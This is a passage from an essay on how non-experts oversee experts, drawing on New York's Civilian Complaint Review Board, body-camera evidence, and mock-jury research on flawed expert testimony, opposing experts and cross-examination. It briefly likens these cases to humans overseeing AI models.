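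That history comes from *The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources* (Fairley, 2024), which also compares the budgets of 13 investigative bodies between 2016 and 2020. On average, they received 0.58% as much money as the police departments they oversaw, ranging from 0.15% in Long Beach to 1.37% in San Francisco. Only two received more than 1%, which is commonly seen as the minimum. Fairley used to run Chicago's civilian investigative agency and has an interest in arguing for bigger budgets, but the figures themselves are straightforward.

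Larger budgets may not be enough. Chicago's law guarantees its agency at least 1% of the police budget, but the agency's pending cases still rose from 1,017 in 2017 to 1,835 in 2020. Fairley warns that city leaders tend to treat such a minimum as a maximum. The bodies in the study also struggled to keep experienced investigators, and few had direct access to the police records they needed. Investigators who have to ask the police for each document can lose months even if no one openly refuses to cooperate.

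### New York's unused findings

New York's board is the largest in the country, with more than 200 employees. The police commissioner chooses three of its 15 members from people who have worked in law enforcement, and the other 12 must not have done so. Since 2013 the board's own lawyers have prosecuted most of the serious cases. But the commissioner has the final say on every penalty and can overrule both the board and the verdict of a disciplinary trial.

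The CCRB publishes a concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the commissioner imposes at least the penalty the board recommended. The rate was 30% in 2024, a record low, and 84% in 2025.

The board had not suddenly become much better at investigating. State law generally gives the city 18 months from an incident to begin disciplinary proceedings. In 2024 the police department dropped 890 cases, saying the board's recommendations had arrived too close to the deadline, though some had arrived more than 60 days before it. The department dropped another 128 cases for this reason in early 2025, before Jessica Tisch, the police commissioner, ended the practice.

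Disagreement about how harshly to punish officers can't explain much of this. The board bases its recommendations on the police department's own penalty guidelines, which assign a number of days to each type of misconduct. For example, two offences assigned three and five days add up to eight, which falls in the band for a penalty of up to ten lost vacation days. In 2025 the board upheld allegations against 1,757 officers and departed from the guidelines in only nine cases.

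A high concurrence rate does not prove that the board's findings are correct, because the commissioner could be accepting mistakes. But the 890 dropped cases show that an oversight body can detect misconduct, at least by its own standard of proof, without the officer facing any discipline. In those cases, complainants had come forward, investigators had collected the evidence and the board had found against the officers.

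The board's own delays made it vulnerable to this. It has received more than 5,500 complaints in each of the past three years, and in 2025 it had so few investigators that it closed some types of complaint without a full investigation. That year it upheld allegations against 1,757 officers, but it finished the cases of 1,109 of them (63%) with less than 60 days to spare. More investigators would help it finish sooner. Until it does, a future commissioner could bring back the old practice and discard most of its findings.

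## What recordings add to an overseer's evidence

Many complaints about the police come down to the complainant's word against the officer's. CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) describes two such cases that New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board closed in December 2025. In one, a woman said an officer had grabbed her shirt and pulled her off the front steps of her building. Body-camera footage showed him taking her hand, after which she stood up and walked away by herself, and the board cleared him. In the other, a woman said she had asked for medical help in custody but never received it, while the officer said she had turned it down. The board had no recording of the exchange and no independent witness, so it could not decide.

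New York's police began rolling out body cameras on a large scale, precinct by precinct, in April 2017, and more than 24,000 officers now have them. The rollout is a test of how much better outsiders judge experts once they no longer depend on the experts' own accounts.

### More findings in both directions

The board's first study of the cameras covered 318 fully investigated complaints with footage, from 2017 to mid-2019. In 23% of complaints with footage, investigators could not determine whether misconduct had occurred, compared with 51% of those with no video of any kind (CCRB, 2020). The table gives the other outcomes from the CCRB's full report, with the last two rows calculated by subtraction. "Exonerated" means that the officer did what the complainant described but was allowed to, and "unfounded" means that the act did not happen.

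| Outcome | With body-camera footage | With no video |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 31% | 13% |
| Exonerated | 30% | 20% |
| Unable to determine | 23% | 51% |
| Unfounded | 15% | 6% |
| Officer not identified | 1% | 10% |

The difference was largest for rudeness. The board substantiated 56% of discourtesy allegations when it had footage and 19% when it did not. For offensive language, the figures were 37% and 15%. Sound accounts for much of the difference. Shop security cameras often record no sound, and silent footage rarely helps to establish what an officer said.

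For every 100 complaints, footage was associated with 18 more substantiated findings and 19 more that cleared the officer. Both increases came from cases that would otherwise have been left unresolved. If footage had only made the board harsher, it would have cleared fewer officers, so the results suggest that investigators became better at telling misconduct from proper conduct, with a higher hit rate and no obvious rise in false alarms. This is not proof, because nobody checked the findings against ground truth, and a board that read too much into ambiguous clips would also decide more cases in both directions.

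The CCRB obtained body-camera footage in 83% of full investigations in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The share of full investigations closed as "unable to determine" fell from 52% in the ten years before cameras to 22% in 2024, according to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2024*, and was 18% in 2025, according to the monthly report.

The share of complaints substantiated rose from 36% to 48% between those two years, while the share exonerated fell from 15% to 12%. These figures don't by themselves show growing severity, because a complaint counts as substantiated if the board upholds any part of it. Among individual allegations, the substantiated share stayed at 21% and the exonerated share rose from 34% to 38%.

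### How much of the change the cameras caused

The 2020 comparison probably exaggerates how much cameras help, because complaints with footage differ in other ways from complaints without it. Finding a video requires knowing roughly when and where the incident happened. In another case from December 2025, a woman could say only that officers had come to her home within a certain month, and her description did not match the officers who had gone there. A complaint that vague is likely to lack both footage and an identified officer, but the missing footage is not why the officer is unknown.

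The board's choices also affect which cases are in each group. Complainants often withdraw or stop responding, and until autumn 2019 the board had no formal policy for cases with footage but no statement from the complainant. It then decided to investigate such cases fully if the footage was clear enough to make a finding likely. This rule adds easily decided cases to the group with footage.

Cases without footage are now too few and too unusual to be a good comparison. In December 2025 the board reported substantiating 49% of investigations with video and 0% of those without. Its totals imply that at most four of the month's 190 full investigations had no video. *Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board* (Darche, 2025) reports that over most of 2025 the board reached a finding in 80.75% of complaints with body-camera footage and 53.71% of those without. This gap of 27 percentage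 points is smaller than the 37 points in the 2020 study, but the later group without footage may include cases with other kinds of video.

Comparing periods avoids some of these problems, but the types of complaint changed too. In January 2024 the board, short of investigators, stopped investigating several kinds of minor complaint unless they came with something more serious. Discourtesy was one of them. It closed 1,440 such complaints that year, and many might have been hard to decide. Suppose it had fully investigated them all and failed to decide 52%, the rate before cameras. The overall share undetermined in 2024 would then have been

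(556 + 0.52 × 1,440) ÷ (2,551 + 1,440) = 33%

where 556 is the number of undetermined cases among the 2,551 that the board did investigate. That is well above the reported 22% but still far below 52%, so the change in policy cannot account for most of the improvement.

The evidence that cameras raised the substantiation rate is weaker. Between 2024 and 2025 the rate rose by 12 points, while the share of investigations with footage rose by 10 points. In the 2020 study, the rate was 18 points higher in cases with footage, so the extra footage should have added only about two points. Something else must explain most of the increase. The board also has new powers to investigate biased policing, untruthful statements and officers' failure to hand out business cards. The police union (the PBA) complains in its own report that three types of allegation made up 42% of the misconduct substantiated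 in 2025. It describes most substantiated complaints as minor infractions, including switching cameras on or off at the wrong time, an offence that did not exist before officers had cameras.

For discourtesy, by contrast, the rate has fallen. In 2025 the board substantiated 25% of the discourtesy allegations it fully investigated, compared with the 56% it had reported for early cases with footage. The early cases may have been unusually clear, or the later ones may differ because the board now considers discourtesy only alongside other allegations. Either way, the 56% figure is a poor guide to what cameras reveal in an ordinary case.

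Force allegations have their own selection problem. *The Influence of Body-Worn Camera Footage on Use-of-Force Investigations* (2025), a paper in *Crime & Delinquency*, uses the board's data to examine the association between footage and substantiated force allegations. Cameras often come loose and stop recording during a struggle, so force cases with incomplete footage may be among the most violent. An association between footage and findings therefore doesn't establish what a working camera would have changed. Because precincts received cameras at different times, a stronger test would compare complaints from the same precinct shortly before and after the cameras arrived, with other precincts as controls.

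### Who controls the footage

The officers decide when to record, and the police department stores the recordings. In 2020 the CCRB reported that officers often switched cameras on late, switched them off early or did not use them at all. They also warned one another that a camera was running, with phrases such as "I went Hollywood" or a brush of the shoulder. The department had trained them to give these warnings. Its lawyers said the aim was to keep sensitive police conversations off the recordings, according to Gotham Gazette's *Initial Report Shows Benefits and Challenges of NYPD Body Camera Program*. But the board found cases in which officers had used the signals to prevent or stop the recording of misconduct. An overseer who can watch only what the expert chooses to record still partly depends on the expert, just as people who read an AI model's written reasoning partly depend on the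 model.

Missing footage can help an officer if it leads investigators to find a complaint unsubstantiated. In Suffolk County, New York, a civilian commission reviews the police department's investigations. Newsday reported that officers had failed to activate cameras in 83 incidents the commission reviewed over 12 months. The commission agreed with the department's findings in 87.4% of 268 cases, but it would not agree that a complaint was unsubstantiated when the reason was missing video or sound.

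When footage exists, New York's board has to ask the police for it. In 2019 each request went through the internal affairs bureau to the department's lawyers, who searched for the video, decided whether the law allowed them to release it, and blurred or removed parts of it. In the first three quarters of 2018 the department answered more than 96% of requests within 20 business days. By the second quarter of 2019 the figure was 1.7%, and the backlog reached nearly 800 requests. In that quarter, 63% of the footage the board received had redactions. Gotham Gazette reported that prosecutors were getting unredacted footage almost automatically within hours.

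The department blamed the delays on a court ruling that let it release footage to the public and left it with more than 1,000 overdue public requests. That may explain the delays, but not the failed searches. In 377 (18.5%) of the 2,033 complaints for which the board eventually received footage, the department had replied at least once that no footage existed or could be found. The board accepts that its own incomplete requests caused some of these errors. In one case, footage that the police had said did not exist later leaked to the Daily News, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2019). The board can count only the mistakes that somebody later discovers, so the true error rate must be at least as high as its figure.

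In November 2019 the police department and the board agreed that the board's investigators could search for footage alongside police staff at a secure site. The police would then have 10 business days to supply a copy, or 25 if it needed redaction. The city's inspector general for the police, OIG-NYPD, said the department had improved its process but concluded that the board needed direct access.

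Waiting times have since fallen. The PBA puts the average at eight days, down from 36 business days in 2019. Yet at the end of 2025, 33 of the board's 140 pending requests were at least 90 days old. These figures can both be right, because slow requests stay pending longer and so are overrepresented in a count taken on one day. The board had made 2,076 requests by mid-November, so those 33 are less than 2% of a year's requests. Most investigators now get footage quickly, but in a few cases they still wait months, which uses up part of the 18 months the city usually has to begin discipline.

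A bill introduced in November 2025 would have let the board's staff search and view footage on the police department's servers in real time (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 1451*, 2025). Darche, the board's executive director, argued that the main benefit would be independence, since even an honest police employee who searches for a video is making decisions in an investigation of the police. The City Council passed the bill in December, but Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it. In January 2026 a group of civil liberties and legal organisations, including Reinvent Albany (2026), urged the Council to reconsider its reported decision not to override the veto, pointing out that oversight agencies in Chicago, Denver, Seattle and Washington, D.C. already had direct access.

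The union's main legal objection was that the department could not comply without breaking state law on sealed arrests. The bill's supporters replied that it covered only unsealed footage and required the board to obey the sealing laws. That limit would keep some of the most useful footage out of reach, because an unlawful stop can lead to an arrest that a court later dismisses and seals. Darche told the Council that the board would need an exemption from those laws to get the full benefit. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a package of police reforms in October 2026. *Mayor Mamdani Directs First Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) lists, among other steps, $2.6 million more for the police inspector general, but it does not list direct access for the board.

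### Different viewers, different verdicts

Even full access would not settle every case, because people can watch the same video and disagree about what happened. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of a police officer who had rammed a fleeing driver's car and left the driver paralysed. The majority thought that no reasonable juror could watch the police video and doubt that the driver was dangerous, and put the video on the Court's website. For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed it to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but a sizeable minority did not. Liberals, Black viewers and people on low incomes were more likely to take the driver's side.

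These viewers answered a survey on their own, whereas New York's cases go to panels of three board members who have the whole file and a legal analysis. Discussion and legal standards may reduce such differences. But the study suggests that the verdict in a contested case could depend on which three members sit on the panel, even when the recording is clear.

The camera's position also affects how viewers judge intent. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 people, using staged scenes and real police videos. Viewers thought an officer had acted less intentionally when they watched an incident through the officer's own body camera than through a dashboard camera. This is partly because people wearing a camera barely appear in their own footage, and viewers attribute less intent to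 someone they can hardly see. A board that relies mainly on body cameras may therefore be a little too lenient in judging whether an officer meant to hurt someone. Footage from a second officer or a bystander would help correct this.

### Seeing a tactic without being able to judge it

The PBA (2025) reported that Patrick Hendry, the union's president, objected to direct access for people who "don't value or understand your work". His objection is weak when overseers are judging whether an officer swore at someone, but much stronger when they are judging whether the officer handled a dangerous situation well.

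The board's 2025 findings differ sharply between these two kinds of question. The table includes only allegations where the board found that the officer had done what the complainant described, and so had to judge whether the conduct was proper.

| Type of allegation | Found improper | Found proper | Share found improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourtesy | 345 | 321 | 52% |
| Abuse of authority, such as unlawful searches | 2,514 | 3,118 | 45% |
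| Force | 222 | 2,169 | 9% |

Officers may lawfully use force in many situations but have few good reasons to be rude, so the low figure for force could be correct. It could also mean that civilians give officers the benefit of the doubt on tactics they do not understand. More footage would not show which explanation is right, because the board had already accepted in all these cases that the officer used force.

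A viewer can see an officer shoot a man who is approaching with a knife, but may not know whether a better officer would have avoided the shooting by staying further back, talking for longer or waiting for help. Any mistake the officer made in this case would be a technical error.

Professional investigators and board members can disagree about such cases too. In March 2024, officers shot and killed Win Rozario, a 19-year-old in a mental health crisis. The board's staff found that the officers had followed the department's guidelines, but the board charged two of them with misconduct (Warren, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani orders review of NYPD use of force policies*). Staff and board members had the same file, so better access to the evidence would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

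## How well jurors spot a flawed expert

Jurors are the best-studied non-expert overseers, mainly because researchers can plant the errors themselves. They invent a trial, put a flaw in an expert's testimony, and test whether people acting as jurors trust that expert less than one whose work is sound.

The method also separates sensitivity, which means trusting weak evidence less than strong evidence, from general scepticism, which means trusting all experts less. General scepticism catches more bad experts but also produces more false alarms.

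### Three planted flaws

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, ran a typical experiment of this kind with 223 jury-eligible people in southern California. Each read a 16-page summary of a trial in which a ten-year-old girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. A psychologist testified for the defence that suggestive questions can distort a child's memory, and described a study of 200 children. In that study, a medical student gave each child a check-up, and a research assistant posing as a nurse later asked the children what had happened.

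In the sound version, the assistant asked half the children neutral questions and the other half suggestive ones, without knowing what result the psychologist expected. Other participants read a version with one of three flaws, which are easier to see in a trial of a cold remedy:

- **Missing control group.** Everyone takes the remedy and most people recover within a week, but they might have recovered anyway. In the psychologist's study, all the children heard suggestive questions.
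- **Confound.** The people who take the remedy also stay in bed, while the others go to work, so rest could explain the difference. In the psychologist's study, the neutral questions were about the main events of the check-up and the suggestive ones were about minor details, which children may remember less well however anyone asks.
- **Biased experimenter.** The person recording the symptoms knows who took the remedy and expects it to work. In the psychologist's study, the assistant knew the predicted result before questioning the children.

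McAuliff and Duckworth assigned the versions at random, so any difference between the groups too large to be chance must have come from the flaw. Participants gave a verdict, rated the stepfather's guilt and the quality of the research on seven-point scales, and answered factual questions about what they had read.

| Planted flaw | Jurors who recalled the relevant fact | Rated the research lower than the sound version |
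|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | 93% | Yes |
| Confound | 86% | No significant difference |
| Biased experimenter | 90% | No significant difference |

Nearly all the jurors had taken in the facts, such as that the assistant knew the expected result, but most did not seem to realise why those facts mattered. Similarly, a viewer can see every second of a police shooting and still be unable to judge the officer's tactics. The jurors may have been somewhat sensitive to the two subtler flaws, because their ratings of those versions did not differ significantly from their ratings of the study without a control group either. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one.

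McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) found the same pattern in a civil case about sexual harassment at work, where the expert testified for the plaintiff about how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour. Jurors again marked the research down only when the control group was missing. But in a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only jurors who enjoy demanding mental work reacted to a missing control group. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. At that rate, an average jury of 12 would include about seven people who could, but they would still have to apply the idea to the testimony and convince the others.

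### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

None of the three flaws changed the verdicts in either experiment. Jurors who thought less of the psychologist's research were not detectably more likely to convict the stepfather, even though the research was part of his defence.

Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, found a similar gap with different signs of quality. Their participants read short criminal cases in which the defence relied on a study of false memories with either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In one experiment, laypeople's average confidence in the research was 53 on a 100-point scale for the small studies and 68 for the large ones, but their ratings of the suspect's guilt did not change.

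Preregistration, which means filing the research plan before collecting the data, did not raise the same laypeople's confidence, which averaged 60 with or without it. In a second experiment, laypeople trusted a replication, or a meta-analysis combining many studies, no more than a single new study. People with doctorates did trust replications and meta-analyses more, but their guilt ratings did not change either. Unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain these results, because the researchers defined the terms beforehand and required everyone to pass a test on them before continuing. Ignoring preregistration may not be much of a mistake, though. Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered findings in psychology do not necessarily replicate better.

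The unchanged verdicts are harder to interpret than the ratings. A juror could reasonably believe that leading questions distort memory even if one study of it was flawed, and most of the other evidence in these cases had nothing to do with the expert. The researchers planted the flaw, so they know the expert's research was unsound, but no one knows the right verdict or exactly how far a missing control group should have shifted it.

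### Credentials and clear explanations

Jurors who cannot evaluate the research may evaluate the researcher, as Goldman's novices do. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested when this happens by showing 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The worker's expert had either outstanding or more modest credentials, and gave the same evidence in either plain or technical language. In the plain version he said PCBs caused liver disease in animals, while in the technical version he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The opposing expert always had outstanding credentials and used technical language.

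The jurors estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness:

| Worker's expert | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding credentials | 96% | 53% |
| Modest credentials | 49% | 70% |

Better credentials nearly doubled jurors' probability estimates when the expert's language was technical, but had no significant effect when it was plain. The verdicts followed the same pattern. When the worker's expert used technical language, 91% of jurors favoured the worker if the expert had outstanding credentials, compared with 64% if the credentials were modest. Those percentages represent only about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report the difference as highly significant (p = 0.001), but the test they name, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for those counts. The probability estimates are better evidence, though they come from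 only 54 people.

Much larger experiments have since found credentials less important. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, and in two of the studies had either handled the evidence personally or supervised the laboratory. Neither difference consistently affected verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying jurors found the explanation. Jurors who found it more satisfying thought more highly of the expert, which made them more willing to convict.

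Gittings and colleagues point out that people know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they cannot tell whether it is correct. In the third study they varied how confident, clear and fluent the expert was, but a mistaken witness can be all three. Levy's worry that a polished debater will outshine a genuine expert therefore applies to explanations as well as credentials.

Real jurors do at least engage with the substance of expert testimony. In 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses, they asked experts 257 questions. Hans reports that only 5.8% of these were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. The questions show that the jurors were trying to understand the evidence, but they don't show whether the jurors could find a flaw in it.

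### Whether jurors use an expert's track record

Goldman thought track records were a novice's best hope for judging experts but doubted a juror could ever check one. Proficiency tests could make that possible. An examiner who compares fingerprints, for example, receives pairs of prints whose origin the tester knows, and the results give the jury a measured error rate. The best tests are blind, meaning the examiner believes the prints are ordinary casework.

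Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, gave 1,398 Americans the transcript of a trial that depended on one forensic examiner's match of either a fingerprint or a bite mark. Participants convicted less often when told that the examiner had made six mistakes on blind tests in the past year than when told nothing about the examiner's record. Learning that the examiner had made no mistakes did not make them convict more often, although a perfect record did help in a second study of 1,420 people.

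The jurors took the examiner's record into account, but they often convicted even when it was bad. When the examiner had made six mistakes, they convicted 65% of the time in the first study and 71% in the second, according to *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020), a summary of the work by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. The scores affected their opinions of the examiner but not of the method, so jurors who heard about a poor bite-mark examiner thought no worse of bite-mark comparison.

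Jurors seem to assume that an examiner is good unless someone tells them otherwise. In *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) found that people who heard nothing about an examiner's test results gave the testimony about as much weight as those told the results were excellent. A laboratory with poor results therefore benefits from not disclosing them, so disclosure has to be compulsory for jurors to learn which examiners are weak.

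Mitchell and Garrett also found that jurors responded to how well the examiner had done but not to the type of error, even though the type matters a great deal. Suppose two examiners each take a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints, and each makes 21 mistakes.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| True matches missed, out of 100 | 20 | 1 |
| False matches declared, out of 100 | 1 | 20 |
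| How much a declared match should multiply the odds | 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80 | 0.99 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 5 |

A juror who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the print is the defendant's should be about 99% sure after Examiner A declares a match, but only 83% sure after Examiner B does. Jurors who look only at the total number of mistakes would trust both examiners equally.

Learning the error rate of a whole method also influences jurors, but mainly when they had expected the method to be reliable. CSAFE's *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020) describes an experiment in which 900 people read about a robbery where the only link to the defendant was a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Instructions about error rates reduced guilty votes when the expert declared a definite fingerprint match. They made no difference for voice comparison, which people already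 trusted less, or when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio (a number like the 80 and 5 above) instead.

Another experiment suggests that an expert's admission of possible error does not always make jurors more skeptical. In mock trials described in *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018), the examiner's concession that the analysis might contain errors weakened bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint evidence more credible. In a related experiment, the examiner's experience influenced jurors more than scientific validation of the method did, though experience did not seem to affect the verdict.

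Test results may themselves mislead jurors. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a recent test in which firearms examiners wrongly matched bullets or cartridge cases nearly 20% of the time. If casework were like that test, a declared match could multiply the odds that two items came from the same gun by no more than about five, even if the examiners never missed a true match. But Scurich and Albright warn that a score's meaning depends on the choice of test items, the scoring rules and how closely the test resembles real work. Judging these factors takes training, so a juror given an error rate still has to trust whoever designed the test.

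A little instruction may help jurors spot flawed testimony. Criminal Legal News reports on a four-minute video that explains which statements a forensic examiner can properly make. Mock jurors who had not seen it tended to rate both good and bad testimony highly, while those who had seen it were more likely to give the bad testimony a lower rating. They did not come to distrust fingerprint evidence in general, so the video seems to have made them more sensitive to the quality of the testimony.

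### Judges and lawyers miss the same flaws

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert evidence from reaching jurors. It suggested that they consider factors such as whether some possible observation could prove a theory wrong (falsifiability) and how often a method gives wrong answers.

Many state courts adopted similar rules. For *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges about them. McAuliff and Duckworth report that only 5% of the judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Few asked the interviewer to explain either term. In a separate survey in three states, nearly 80% of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. Few judges have much scientific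 training, and Hans cites a finding that 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges the same kind of test as jurors. The judges read about a proposed expert in a harassment case and decided whether to admit the testimony. They would have excluded it 83% of the time when the expert's study was sound, 89% when it lacked a control group, 83% when it was confounded and 76% when the experimenter was biased. If exclusion counts as flagging a flaw, the judges' false-alarm rate was 83%, about the same as their hit rates. Judges can exclude evidence for other reasons, such as relevance, but the flaws made no significant difference to their decisions.

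Lawyers did no better. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes giving lawyers the same materials and asking whether they would try to exclude the testimony. 95% said they would, whatever the quality of the study behind the testimony. They would therefore challenge almost every flawed expert, but only because they would challenge almost every expert.

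These results weaken one of the main arguments for trusting juries, which is that judges usually agree with them. In a classic study that Hans cites, trial judges agreed with 78% of jury verdicts in both criminal and civil cases, and later research found no more disagreement in complex trials than in simple ones. This is good evidence that jurors are about as competent as judges, but both could reach the same wrong verdict if they overlook the same confound.

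### How far mock juries resemble real ones

Most of these experiments used written summaries, which participants could read at their own pace, and asked for individual verdicts without discussion. The verdicts had no consequences for a real defendant. McAuliff and Duckworth cite an experiment in which written and videotaped testimony produced much the same results, so the format may matter less than the lack of deliberation and consequences.

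Many mock jurors are students or members of online panels. *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* cites earlier research that found no difference between the verdicts of students and non-students. The two groups may still differ in how well they spot flaws, since psychology students may have just learned what a confound is.

Short summaries can also exaggerate the influence of superficial details. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* points out that many experiments give jurors little to judge an expert by except years of experience or a prestigious university. Jurors at a real trial hear much more and may rely less on such details.

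The rating scales can also hide differences. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) studied reactions to testimony about bullet comparisons, and participants overwhelmingly gave the experts high ratings in every version. If nearly everyone chooses the top few points, the scale cannot show that some experts seemed slightly better than others. Ratings on McAuliff and Duckworth's scale did change when the control group was missing, so this problem probably does not fully explain why the other two flaws made so little difference.

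The right answer is rarely known in real trials, but exonerations are an exception, and they show that juries have trusted fingerprint evidence both too much and too little. A jury convicted Stephan Cowans on a mistaken fingerprint match, and he later said that as a juror he would have voted to convict himself. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* also describes juries that convicted innocent people despite fingerprint evidence in their favour. These cases include only trials that went wrong, so they cannot show how often juries misjudge an expert.

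## Whether opposing experts, cross-examination and deliberation help jurors

In most of these experiments, the jurors heard one expert and had to find the flaw unaided. In a real trial, the other side can call its own expert and cross-examine the first one, and the jurors discuss the evidence before they vote. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling counted an opposing expert as a safeguard against bad science. If such safeguards work, jurors who can't find a confound themselves may still reach the right verdict because someone else points it out.

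### Why two interested parties might be enough

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed theoretically in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker who knows very little can still reach the decision a fully informed person would make, if rival parties each reveal the facts that favour them. Proposals to have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge rely on a similar idea.

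Suppose a juror has to set compensation for a worker's back injury. The juror starts from $100,000 and adjusts the figure for each fact that comes out.

| Fact | Effect on the award | Who gains from revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker cannot return to the same job | +$60,000 | Worker |
| The worker needed a second operation | +$30,000 | Worker |
| The worker had back pain before the accident | −$40,000 | Employer |
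| The worker ignored advice to rest | −$20,000 | Employer |

The juror would award $190,000 if only the worker gave evidence and $40,000 if only the employer did. When both give evidence, all four facts come out and the juror awards $130,000, the same as if the juror had known everything. The juror doesn't need to guess what either side would prefer to hide to reach this amount.

Mitchell and Garrett found that people trust an examiner who discloses no test results about as much as one with excellent results. But an examiner with excellent results would mention them, so one who mentions none has probably done badly. A juror who made that inference could manage with hearing only one party. Since people don't seem to make it, jurors probably need to hear from the opposing party too.

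The argument depends on strong assumptions. Facts must be verifiable, so that a party can withhold them but cannot invent them. Each important fact must also be known to someone who gains from revealing it and can afford to do so. If both sides' experts use the same unproven method, neither side gains from exposing it. If a defendant cannot pay for an expert, a flaw in the prosecution's science may never come up.

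Jurors must also give each fact its proper weight. Suppose the earlier back pain shows up only on a scan, and the jurors understand so little of the explanation that they deduct $5,000 for it instead of $40,000. The award is then $165,000, even though both sides have revealed everything. Competition between the parties brings out hidden facts, but jurors can still miss a technical error after someone has described it to them.

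### A second expert makes jurors doubt experts in general

In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tried to explain a discouraging result from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, community members read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied the quality of the expert's research. They also varied whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who discussed the methods behind the defence expert's research.

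An opposing expert could affect jurors in two quite different ways, shown here with invented figures for how many jurors trust the defence expert.

| | Sound research | Flawed research |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% |
| Opposing expert increases sensitivity | 70% | 40% |
| Opposing expert increases general scepticism | 50% | 50% |

The results resembled the last row. Jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at telling good research from bad. The original expert had testified for the defence, so they also convicted more often, whether or not the opposing expert discussed the methods and whether or not the methods were sound. These results suggest that a prosecutor would gain as much from attacking good science as bad.

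Levett looked for the reason in three later studies. One used a sexual harassment trial to examine the role of jurors' attitudes. Another examined how the presentation of the experts' credentials affected opinions of research on children's suggestibility. Attitudes and credentials are both plausible causes. Jurors who already believe that experts say what they are paid to say may take a disagreement as confirmation, and jurors who rely on credentials learn little when both experts have good ones.

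The last study tested changes meant to correct for both influences, using a first-degree murder trial. Levett concluded that the traditional opposing expert was ineffective and that the changes might have potential but needed more research.

Transcripts may understate how much an opposing expert can help jurors. Goldman suggested that novices could learn something by watching whether one expert can answer the other, and a reader sees less of that than a juror in the courtroom. But readers have the advantage of being able to reread difficult passages.

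### What cross-examination can expose

Cross-examination could help jurors more than a second expert could, because any admission comes from the person whose work is in doubt. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera's demanding 2019 study of it. In their invented trial, a psychologist had tested someone's intelligence. In the sound version, the psychologist had no expectation about the score and used a highly reliable test, one that gives a person much the same score each time. In the other versions, either the psychologist expected a particular result or the test was less reliable.

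Some of the 192 mock jurors heard a cross-examination that addressed these problems directly. The psychologist had already explained that a good test must be valid and reliable. Under questioning, she conceded that expectations might have made her results invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. Even this concession, which was plainer than most real witnesses would make, did not help the jurors evaluate the test. However, the experiment had at least six versions, averaging at most 32 people each, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

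Cross-examination taught jurors about missing control groups in two earlier studies. Opposing experts have also made jurors slightly more sensitive to that flaw, but not to confounds. Many adults already understand why a study needs a control group, and a lawyer can probably remind jurors of a familiar idea more easily than teach them a new one during a hostile exchange.

Jurors may also assume that someone else has already checked the science. Palo Alto University reports that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, which suggests they thought anything a judge admitted must be valid. Yet when Chorn and Kovera showed 111 judges the same kinds of testimony, its quality did not affect whether they would admit it. The 95 lawyers in the study rated the less reliable test lower but were no more likely to try to exclude it. A judge may admit doubtful research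 expecting cross-examination to expose it, and jurors may then trust the research because the judge admitted it.

### What discussion adds

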